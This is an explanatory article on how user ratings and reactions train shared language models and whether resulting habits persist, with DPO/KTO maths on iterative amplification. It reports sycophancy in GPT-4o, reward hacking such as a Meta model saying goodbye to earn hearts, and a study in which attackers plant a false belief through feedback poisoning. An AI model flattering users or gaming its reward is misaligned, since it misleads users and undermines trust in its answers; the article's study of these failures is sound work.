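# Can training on user feedback permanently change a language model for all its users?

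## What does it mean for user feedback to change a model for everyone?

Training on user feedback means adjusting a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, according to users' ratings and other reactions. OpenAI and Anthropic place thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the answers of their assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, and may use the clicks to train later versions, which they then offer to all their users. Feedback from some users can therefore change how the model answers everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of its model GPT-4o that flattered people and validated their doubts, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new training signal based on thumbs clicks may have contributed to this behavior.

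### What training adjusts

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to calculate which word is likely to come next. Training changes these weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are close to random at the start of training and improve after millions of sentences, each of which shifts the weights slightly.

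Since "right", "around" and "back" all fit, the model picks among them partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. A model's habit is therefore a matter of how often it does something. Feedback makes praise more probable through small changes to many numbers at once, rather than by writing a rule such as "praise the user" into the weights. As a result, the model contains no entry for a particular click that someone could look up and delete.

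Developers build an assistant in stages. They first train a base model on an enormous amount of text. This model can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they then train it to imitate example answers, which at OpenAI come from people or existing models. Next, the model writes its own answers, the developers score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines scores for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer. How much each score counts affects the resulting model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at any point in this process. A company can put it into service or train it further.

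Preference tuning is training that makes a model more likely to give well-rated answers and less likely to give badly rated ones. It uses a user feedback signal, a number that the developer derives from users' ratings or behaviour. Nobody has yet rated the new answers that the model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on past ratings to predict how well people would rate a new answer. They then use its score in place of a human rating. Other methods use the ratings directly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study of what hostile users can do through rating buttons, used two of these. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) uses single ratings, each a thumbs up or down on one answer, while DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) needs pairs of answers to the same question and a judgment of which is better.

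### From a click to a release

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks for an opinion on a business plan, gets a warm reply and clicks thumbs-up. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's policy for Claude is similar. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. Both policies permit training, but neither company promises that any given click will have an effect.

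OpenAI then takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data before using it. Next, it pools the rating with other people's, because developers normally train in batch updates, rounds in which they train on accumulated data and produce a new checkpoint for release. The click doesn't change the weights until the next round is complete, so if the user asks about the same business plan a minute later, the answer comes from the same weights.

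During the batch update, the developer converts the pooled ratings into a signal, either directly or through a reward model, and training adjusts the model's weights to increase that signal. If people who submit business plans tend to rate warm replies above frank ones, warm replies become more likely. Replies about essays, symptoms and marriages may become warmer too, because the same weights produce them.

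The new checkpoint then goes through tests. OpenAI listed four kinds in 2025:

- automatic evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding
- hands-on sessions with experienced staff
- safety evaluations
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use with those of everyone else

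User preferences thus serve as both a training signal and a criterion for release. If users like a flawed habit, the A/B test is poorly suited to catching it, because it measures the same approval that training rewarded. A checkpoint that passes replaces the old one in the product. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in the year after its launch in May 2024.

### Weights, prompts and memories

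A company that serves a model to millions of people runs many identical copies of one checkpoint, rather than a separate set of weights for each person. Once the new checkpoint is in service, the warmer manner reaches even people who have never clicked a rating button and people whose conversations the company does not train on. By default, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business customers' content, although Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, in the version for commercial products, makes an exception for conversations that a customer rates. Exclusion from the training data protects a customer's content, but the customer still uses a model that other people's ratings have changed.

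Much of what users experience as a change in "the model" comes from changes to the text it receives, with the weights left alone. This text usually includes a system prompt, a set of instructions and background facts that the company places before the user's first question in each conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company uses one in its web, desktop and mobile apps and revises it from time to time, and that the revisions do not apply to developers who reach the model through the API, the interface for other companies' software. A new system prompt can therefore alter an app's behaviour for all its users at once, just as new weights can, but the company can remove an instruction by editing the text, and it no longer affects the next conversation. When OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o, it changed the system prompt first, late on a Sunday night, and then spent about 24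 hours putting the older weights back.

Stored memories and personal settings work the same way, but for one account. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* compares memory to custom instructions, the standing requests that a user can write in the settings. The system may add relevant information from past chats to new ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws memories from a user's many past conversations, and in 2026 it released a more capable version. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the newer version, describes the process as a way for ChatGPT to "learn" from conversations, but the process only adds context to that user's later chats. A user who mentions being vegetarian once may get meatless recipes from then on, but other users' recipes don't change. If many users gave thumbs-up to meatless recipes and the company trained on those ratings, the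 next checkpoint might suggest meatless recipes to everyone.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how users can correct or delete what the assistant has stored about them, but no user can delete a change to the weights. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information for training when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. A user's private preference can then affect the shared weights through training, as a rating can.

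### Who an update does not reach

Developers who use the API can often choose a fixed version of a model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that a model ID such as claude-sonnet-4-6 always refers to the same snapshot. The company releases updated versions under new IDs and leaves the old weights unchanged, so an app that uses a fixed version keeps its behaviour when the consumer product changes. OpenAI also offers "chat-latest", a name that always points to the current ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new snapshots under that name on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. With the November snapshot, the company recommended its GPT-6.2 models for production use instead. An app that began using chat-latest with the June snapshot would have changed models three times by the end of November, with no change to its code.

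Pinning only postpones an update, because companies retire old versions. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. For example, in April 2026 OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the last day in the API for the original GPT-4o snapshot of May 2024, and recommended GPT-5.5 as the substitute. A developer who switches gets whatever habits the newer model has acquired.

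A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Anthropic warns that changes to the surrounding software, such as request routing or safety filters, occasionally cause small differences in what users see. A sudden shift in tone is therefore weak evidence of retraining until someone has confirmed which checkpoint, prompt and serving software were in use.

### Accidental and planted bias

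Feedback can distort a model without anyone intending it. People who give a flattering answer a thumbs-up usually do like it. But the model can become biased if its developer treats those ratings as proof that the answer was good and trains on them.

Rewards other than user ratings can go wrong in the same way. OpenAI found that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. The case suggests that a reward meant for a small part of a product can change how the model behaves elsewhere.

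A planted bias comes from someone who chooses ratings to install a particular behaviour. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker had no access to the company's systems and could only write prompts and rate answers. The attacker therefore had to coax the model into producing the desired statement before approving it. Each such exchange is a poisoned example, a training example that someone supplies or rates in order to plant a behaviour. After preference tuning on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned ratings, the model asserted that an invented animal existed, including in contexts quite unlike the attacker's prompts. The researchers simulated the feedback logs and worked mainly with a small open model, Zephyr-7B-beta, so they showed that such an attack can work, but not how well a commercial service's defences would stop it.

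The two kinds of bias call for different precautions. A company cannot remove an accidental bias by discarding suspicious accounts, because the bias comes from large numbers of ordinary customers. A planted bias may come from a single account and concern a subject too narrow for general tests to cover, but unusual rating patterns might reveal it. Once ratings of either kind pass the filters, training treats them the same way, because the calculation that adjusts the weights uses a thumbs-up only as a number, with no information about the motive behind it.

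### Three meanings of "permanent"

People who ask whether such a change is permanent may have any of three things in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

**A change can last for as long as the company serves the checkpoint.** Conversations do not alter the weights, so a habit in the weights does not wear off with use, and a user who objects to it corrects at most the current conversation. An investigator could test whether a habit lasts in this sense by asking the model the same questions many times over several weeks, from new accounts without memories and, if possible, through the API without the app's system prompt. The habit should stay more frequent than in the previous checkpoint throughout. If it fades while the checkpoint and serving software stay the same, it is not permanent in this sense. If it disappears as soon as the system prompt or memories are removed, it probably never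 came from the weights alone. The change ends for everyone who uses the product if the company rolls back to an earlier checkpoint.

One test of permanence is whether a habit learned from user feedback survives further training of the same weights. To check this, a developer can take two copies of a model, only one of which has had the biased feedback, and give both identical further training. If the first copy still shows the habit more often than the second, the habit has survived. If the difference has gone, the evidence points to wash-out, the fading of an installed behaviour during training on unrelated material. A single measurement can mislead, however, because the new training may only have produced suppression, where the behaviour no longer shows but the capacity for it remains in the weights. Relapse, the return of the behaviour after more training or in particular contexts, would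 reveal this. The result also depends on the amount and kind of later training. A habit that survives a thousand unrelated examples may not survive ten thousand, or a hundred chosen specifically to remove it.

**Reappearing in successor models.** A successor model starts from a fresh base model, so it doesn't inherit the weight changes caused by the old feedback. The habit can return only through something outside the old weights, such as stored ratings or a faulty reward that the developer reuses, or answers from the old model that are used as training examples. Rolling back the old model prevents none of this. The same may apply between two updates of one product, since OpenAI describes its ChatGPT updates as new rounds of training that begin from a base model, and the new model would then have to learn the habit again.

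To confirm inheritance, researchers would need to compare two successors that differ only in whether they received this inherited material, and find the habit more often in the one that did. If the two behaved alike, the inheritance claim would fail for that material. A habit's reappearance in a successor is weak evidence of inheritance, because new users may independently reward the same flattery. Mentions of goblins became more common from one OpenAI model to the next, which could be due to inheritance or to a reward that remained in use throughout.

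## How do user reactions get into the next update?

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, have each described how they train on user reactions. These reactions range from a click on a thumb icon to a programmer's decision to keep a line of code. Some rounds of training start from the model people have just been using, and others start from an earlier one. That choice largely determines whether a habit from one update remains in the weights after the next.

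### Building an update from a base model

In May 2025, shortly after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI published its procedure for updating the model in ChatGPT. For each update, OpenAI goes back to a base model and repeats supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, several weighted reward signals score the model's own answers. Staff often test many small adjustments to this process separately before combining them in a single model.

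OpenAI's April 2025 update combined changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and recent data. It added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another reward signal alongside the existing ones. If users gave a thumbs-up to answers that praised weak essays, while the signal for correctness scored blunter answers higher, the relative weights of the two signals would determine which kind of answer training made more likely. OpenAI considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it believes that the changes in this update together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

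### Training on hearts

OpenAI's account does not specify how much weight the thumbs signal received. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports such figures for an experiment at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to attach a heart.

The researchers first checked which reactions were associated with users returning. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5 percent higher odds. These are only correlations, and people who already enjoy a chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

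Users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so the researchers assembled a million answers in which one in ten had a heart. They labelled answers with a heart 1 and the rest 0, and trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 model to estimate how likely an answer was to get a heart. This reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering out such examples helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

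They then used the reward model to train a larger Llama 3, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one that scored best. In all three versions, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Training took one to two days on 256 high-end processors.

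Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The moderate version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the baseline. The aggressive version received 28 percent more, a rise from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The answers also became more cheerful in general. The helpfulness score fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one.

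The aggressive version also said goodbye too often. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 percent of its answers, compared with 0.72 percent of the baseline's, sometimes when the user had given no sign of leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, so the reward model had learned from when people click as well as from what they like.

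Meta could also use its reward model to help decide which version to release. The reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts was compared with real users' reactions for ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model, none trained on hearts. The score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts when users tried those versions. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to block releases that would please users less. They would also check safety and factual accuracy, because the score mostly measures a positive tone.

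### A new checkpoint every few hours

Meta was already using repeated rounds of feedback in 2023, when it collected comparisons from paid annotators in weekly batches and used them to train successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model. Cursor has shortened the interval between rounds to hours and learns from its customers instead of annotators.

Cursor's first feedback loop trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* with a simplified example. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If programmers accept 40 percent of a certain kind of suggestion, the average reward for showing it is 0.15, and training makes the model show it more often. If they accept only 10 percent, the average is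 −0.15, and the model learns to show nothing instead.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the model improved mostly by making fewer unwanted ones.

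In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain, a cycle has these steps:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint and collects billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from people's interactions with it.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
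3. Training calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, which include programming tasks from its own engineers' work.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, the new checkpoint goes into service.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor reported that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting times fell by 10.3 percent. It didn't report the number of users or the margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller changes are. In August 2026, Cursor still advertised that it released an improved checkpoint several times a day.

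This method has to work quickly because reactions go out of date as the model changes. If last week's model filled code with needless comments and today's doesn't, training on last week's complaints can make today's model write too few. Cursor therefore tries to train each checkpoint on reactions to that same checkpoint, or a very recent one. Even then, the reactions are a noisy signal, and each step needs a lot of data. In a simulation, developers can let a model attempt one task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but a customer normally sees only one attempt.

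A company cannot train a model on user reactions from the start, because people will not use a bad model and so will not give feedback on it. Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, made this point in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Cursor first trains Composer on code and simulated tasks, then uses live reactions to refine it once it is already good.

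### Continuing a checkpoint or starting again

In Cursor's live loop, each round of training starts from the checkpoint that users have just been using. A small shift, such as asking more questions before editing, therefore carries over into the next round, where further reactions can strengthen or reverse it. At five hours a cycle, more than thirty rounds can fit in a week, so a slight bias in the reward can build up quickly. The company can also correct it quickly if someone notices.

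Cursor's method relies on fresh reactions, so old ones matter mainly through the changes they have already made to the weights. An OpenAI update built from a base model starts without any changes from earlier ratings, so those ratings affect it only if OpenAI uses them again. OpenAI has not said whether it does. Its account also dates from the GPT-4o period, so it is weaker evidence about how the company updates its current models.

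Meta's experiment falls between these two procedures. All three versions were trained from the same Llama 3 assistant, with a penalty for moving far from it. They kept whatever habits that assistant already had, but the aggressive version learned its new cheerfulness in its own training rather than inheriting it from the moderate version.

Cursor restarts as well, though much less often. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It trained this model further on code and then ran reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. So nothing that Composer 1.5 had learned from live users carried over to Composer 2 through its weights, although Cursor could have reused the same rewards. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names the same Kimi checkpoint as the base for the next version, which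 leaves open whether Composer 2.5 also includes some of Composer 2's later training. The company is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

A developer who goes back to the base model must repeat the training that followed it. Cursor estimates that 85 percent of the computing behind Composer 2.5 went into training after the Kimi checkpoint. A company that wants to respond to its users daily therefore has a strong reason to continue from the latest checkpoint, and may go back to a base only for a major release.

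### Who reacts

Users rate very few answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 programmers at Google using an internal coding chat. They gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. For commercial services, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites rates of 0.5 to 5 percent, with some topics drawing 10 to 30 times as many ratings as others.

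A company with hundreds of millions of users gets plenty of data even if users rate only one message in a thousand. But the people who click differ from those who don't, and collecting more clicks does not correct this. Suppose an answer satisfies 900 of 1,000 users. If one satisfied user in a hundred clicks thumbs-up and one dissatisfied user in ten clicks thumbs-down, the company receives nine positive ratings and ten negative ones, so an answer that most users liked looks slightly unpopular. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* uses this tenfold gap in click rates as the upper limit in its simulations, and the real gap may be smaller or run the other way.

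Thumbs ratings on Claude have a similar weakness. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use the assistant, the users who click are self-selected and may be more likely to rate exchanges that went notably well or badly, which would leave ordinary exchanges under-represented. At Meta, hearts cluster in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonds with the AI. The versions trained on hearts made their largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. When a company trains shared weights on such reactions, companionship chats help shape the model for everyone, including people who ask for help with a spreadsheet.

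A missing reaction is also hard to interpret. Meta counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, although most people who liked an answer presumably didn't leave one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) raises the same problem with copying, since a satisfied user may have no reason to copy a reply. Users also copy some kinds of answer more than others, so a code snippet may score better than an equally good explanation simply because the user needs to paste it somewhere.

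### Reactions without a rating button

Companies can get far more data from what people do after an answer than from feedback buttons. In the Google logs, Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each message that followed an answer. About 8 percent of turns had a positive or negative tone, more than thirteen times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Negative turns outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The classifier agreed with human judges in 75 percent of the cases they checked.

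In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) checked public chatbot conversations by hand and found some form of feedback in roughly 30 percent of them. Of 101 instances, 37 were repeated or rephrased requests, 24 were requests for clarification, and only nine were positive. This imbalance makes sense, because a correction helps the user get a better answer and a compliment usually does not. The researchers then had a language model search the same conversations for feedback. It marked 134 passages, 58 of which matched the human annotations. Some of the other 76 were debatable, but others were ordinary new questions, which a company that trained on every marked passage would treat as complaints.

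Later researchers have tried to discard unclear reactions. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instructs a small model to decide first whether a user has given a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort do not count. This should produce cleaner data, but it leaves out people who rarely state their opinion plainly.

Training can also use a follow-up message without turning it into a rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for only yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The paper's method calculates the probability of each word in the original answer twice, first given the question alone and then with the complaint added. Training then makes a word less likely in future answers if the complaint lowered its probability, and more likely if the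 complaint raised it.

The researchers applied this to 14,000 real conversations. A model with eight billion weights improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on a test that compares its answers with another model's. A smaller model gained more on that test, from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 percent on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The complaints in the data were about answers from older OpenAI models, so reactions to one company's model can change another's. The experiment used a fixed collection of conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) did too, and left a continually updated public model for future work. Neither study shows what happens when such a method runs for many rounds on reactions to its own changes.

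Cursor reported two measures, kept edits and annoyed follow-ups. An edit that stays in the code has at least passed some practical test, whereas a heart may only show that the user liked the tone. But code can also stay because nobody has noticed a bug. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, too soon for many faults to appear. A follow-up message shows how the user felt about the answer, and Nam and colleagues point out that people can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased by one that is subtly wrong.

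Reactions can enter training less directly, through the design of the reward. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-finding model that the companies Applied Compute and Cognition built for a code editor. The developers measured how long colleagues testing an early version waited before switching away, and used the distribution of waiting times to penalise slow answers. Complaints about false alarms also led them to make the reward favour precision. The testers' impatience therefore affected the finished model's weights, although no individual tester's reaction was used as a training label.

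### Whose conversations companies may use

Privacy settings narrow the sample further. If a ChatGPT user opts out of training, the choice applies only to new conversations. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats, regardless of the user's setting. It also does not train on organisations' data by default, though they can choose to share feedback and other material. Codex, the company's programming assistant, has a separate setting for training on a user's full coding environment.

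If a user has opted out of training, giving a response a thumbs up or thumbs down can still allow OpenAI to train on that conversation, according to its *Data Controls FAQ*. Among people who opt out, OpenAI may therefore learn only from those who rate responses, which adds to the bias towards people with something to praise or complain about.

Anthropic uses ordinary consumer chats to improve Claude if the user allows it, and excludes incognito chats. It may also use conversations it has flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. It treats thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback separately and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Cursor may train on prompts, code and editor actions when a user turns off Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

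In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) listed DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI as training on user inputs by default. Anthropic was the only exception among the seven developers. Two months later, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all the developers in its sample used chats for training by default and that some offered no way to opt out. Companies may select much less data for training than these policies allow.

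### What companies do not disclose

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users as one of several sources for datasets of trillions of tokens. It does not specify how much of the data comes from users, separate ratings from conversations, or identify the stage of training at which OpenAI uses them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. But even a full list of content would not show how strongly training rewarded a thumbs-up.

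In the Sequoia interview, Cassano declined to describe Composer's reward signal. Cursor has published the simplified reward for Tab and its A/B measures for Composer, but not the formula that turns a programmer's behaviour into a reward. Meta disclosed the weights it gave hearts in one experiment but removed the underlying numbers from its chart of predicted and actual hearts.

To estimate how long a habit might last, outsiders would need to know which checkpoint each update started from, how much weight user reactions had, and whether the company kept old ratings for later rounds. OpenAI has disclosed the starting checkpoint for its GPT-4o updates, and Meta has disclosed both the starting checkpoint and the weight of user reactions for its experiment. Cursor has said that its live training loop builds on the checkpoint it is already serving to users, but not whether the reactions it collected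 for one version of Composer also help train the next.

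## How does training turn a slight preference into a lasting change?

Preference tuning usually penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, a copy whose weights stay fixed during each round of training. The penalty limits how much one batch of ratings can change the model. But some developers replace the reference with the latest model before each new round, so a slight preference among users can add up to a large change in the model's behaviour over several rounds.

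### Reward and penalty

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective as:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ q)

- x is a prompt, y is an answer to it, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer.
- p is the model in training, and p(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y. q is the reference model.
- KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p(y | x) / q(y | x)) over the answers that p writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart.
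- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

This objective has an exact solution:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In the best possible model, each answer's probability equals its probability under the reference times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities. The odds of one answer against the other therefore change by a factor of exp(reward gap/β).

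β is often a small number such as 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 makes the reward gap ten times larger, and the exponential then turns it into a multiplier, so a small difference in reward can have a large effect on behaviour. But because the formula multiplies existing probabilities, it cannot create an answer that the reference never gives. A multiplier of 7 raises an answer from one in a thousand to only about seven in a thousand.

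### The DPO and KTO losses

DPO and KTO each define a loss, a number that training reduces by adjusting the weights. Both use s(x, y) = ln(p(y | x) / q(y | x)), which is positive if the model is more likely than the reference to give answer y to prompt x, and negative if it is less likely.

In DPO, if y₊ is the answer that the rater preferred and y₋ the other, the loss is:

DPO loss = average of −ln σ(β · [s(x, y₊) − s(x, y₋)])

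The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the model and the reference are usually identical, so both s values are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other, the loss with β = 0.1 falls only to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the largest effect on the weights.

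DPO assumes that a person prefers one answer to another with probability σ(reward gap). If 55 percent of raters prefer a flattering answer to a plain one, the implied reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define the loss for each rated answer as follows, and training reduces the average:

thumbs-up: λ₊ · (1 − σ(β · [s(x, y) − z₀]))

thumbs-down: λ₋ · (1 − σ(β · [z₀ − s(x, y)]))

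z₀ is an estimate of KL(p ‖ q), so KTO compares the change in one answer with how far the model has moved overall. λ₊ and λ₋ set the importance of positive and negative ratings, and both are 1 by default. β again controls how readily the model moves away from the reference, although it enters the derivation differently than in DPO.

The λ weights matter for user feedback because one kind of rating may be much rarer than the other. When there are ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ₋ to 1 and λ₊ between 10 and 15. Each thumbs-up then counts at least ten times as much as a thumbs-down, which also increases the influence of the few people who give a thumbs-up.

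If a style gets 55 thumbs-up and 45 thumbs-down, all weighted equally, each thumbs-up makes the style more likely and each thumbs-down makes it less likely. The net effect is to make the style more likely, but only a tenth as strongly as if all 100 ratings had been thumbs-up. At 50 percent approval, the ratings cancel out.

### From 5 percent to 96 percent

Suppose a model flatters the user in 5 percent of its answers. Users who rate these answers give them a thumbs-up 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for plain answers. The developer sets the reward to the log-odds of a thumbs-up, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative ratings. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which presents a method for training on single ratings, interprets rewards this way.

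The reward for flattering answers is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, and for plain answers it is ln(0.50/0.50) = 0. With β = 0.1, a value that Ethayarajh and colleagues found to work well in most cases, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The original odds were 5 to 95, or 0.053, and they become 0.39, so 28 percent of answers are now flattering.

DPO leads to the same figure if 55 percent of raters choose the flattering answer over a plain one. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the model still usually gives the plain answer, even though most raters prefer flattery, because the reference model gave plain answers much more often.

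The penalty explains why flattery stops rising at 28 percent. An increase from 5 to 28 percent raises the average reward by 0.046, with a penalty of 0.029. An increase from 5 to 74 percent would raise the reward by 0.139, but the penalty would be 0.167.

If the developer then makes the 28 percent model the reference for the next round, the penalty starts again from zero. Going from 28 to 74 percent adds a penalty of only 0.046, for a gain of 0.093. The odds of flattery rise by another factor of 7.4, and the third round raises flattery to 96 percent. The table also includes a reference that averages the log-odds of flattery of the original model and the latest one. After round 3, users no longer favour either style.

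| Round | Do ratings favour flattery? | Latest model as reference | Half original, half latest | Original model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | Yes | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | Yes | 74% | 52% | 28% |
| 3 | Yes | 96% | 64% | 28% |
| 4 | No | 96% | 23% | 5% |
| 5 | No | 96% | 11% | 5% |

When the latest model is the reference, neutral ratings don't change the habit, because a reward gap of zero multiplies the odds of flattery by 1. Users would have to dislike flattery as much as they once liked it, for three rounds, to bring it back down to 5 percent. When the original model is the reference, the habit lasts only while users keep rating flattery higher.

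### Evidence that changes accumulate

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed a choice among a fixed set of answers to one prompt. They proved that if people's preferences form a consistent ranking and the latest model always serves as the reference, the advantages add up from round to round until the top answer has almost all the probability. A partly fixed reference prevents complete collapse onto one answer, but the probabilities can still be very lopsided. They focused on Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO, and reached similar conclusions for DPO.

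They also calculated 3,000 rounds for each of 4,924 consistent sets of preferences, derived from people's scores of real answers. Giving the latest model more weight in the reference reduced the variety of answers. In 118 other sets, preferences were circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and the probabilities could keep fluctuating. These calculations updated the probabilities of four answers directly, so they support the mathematics but don't show how closely a language model would follow it.

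Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran a similar test on actual language models. They used DPO to give a model a slight tendency, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. In each later round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When training continued from the latest model, which also served as the reference, the tendency reliably grew stronger, in some runs until it was extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the tendency grew in only one case, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second round.

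This simulated bias was far stronger than 55 percent approval, because the newer answer won every comparison. Strong growth also damaged the answers. In one DPO example, sentences had become very short by the fourth round. Real users might stop approving of such answers, and a company might notice the damage when it tests the model.

According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), repeated DPO typically uses the latest model as the reference, so an error from noisy ratings in one round carries over into the objective of the next. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) describes training models this way for mathematics and coding. But a developer can continue training from the latest checkpoint and still use an older model as the reference, so knowing the starting checkpoint is not enough to tell which column of the table applies.

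### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that every round of training reaches the exact optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula and treats this as an idealisation. Real training takes a limited number of steps and may stop well short of the optimum. If each round covered only half the distance in log-odds, flattery would take two rounds to reach 28 percent, even with the latest model as the reference. Flattery would also fall gradually. Under a fixed reference, the first round of neutral ratings would lower it from 28 to about 13 percent, rather than to the original 5.

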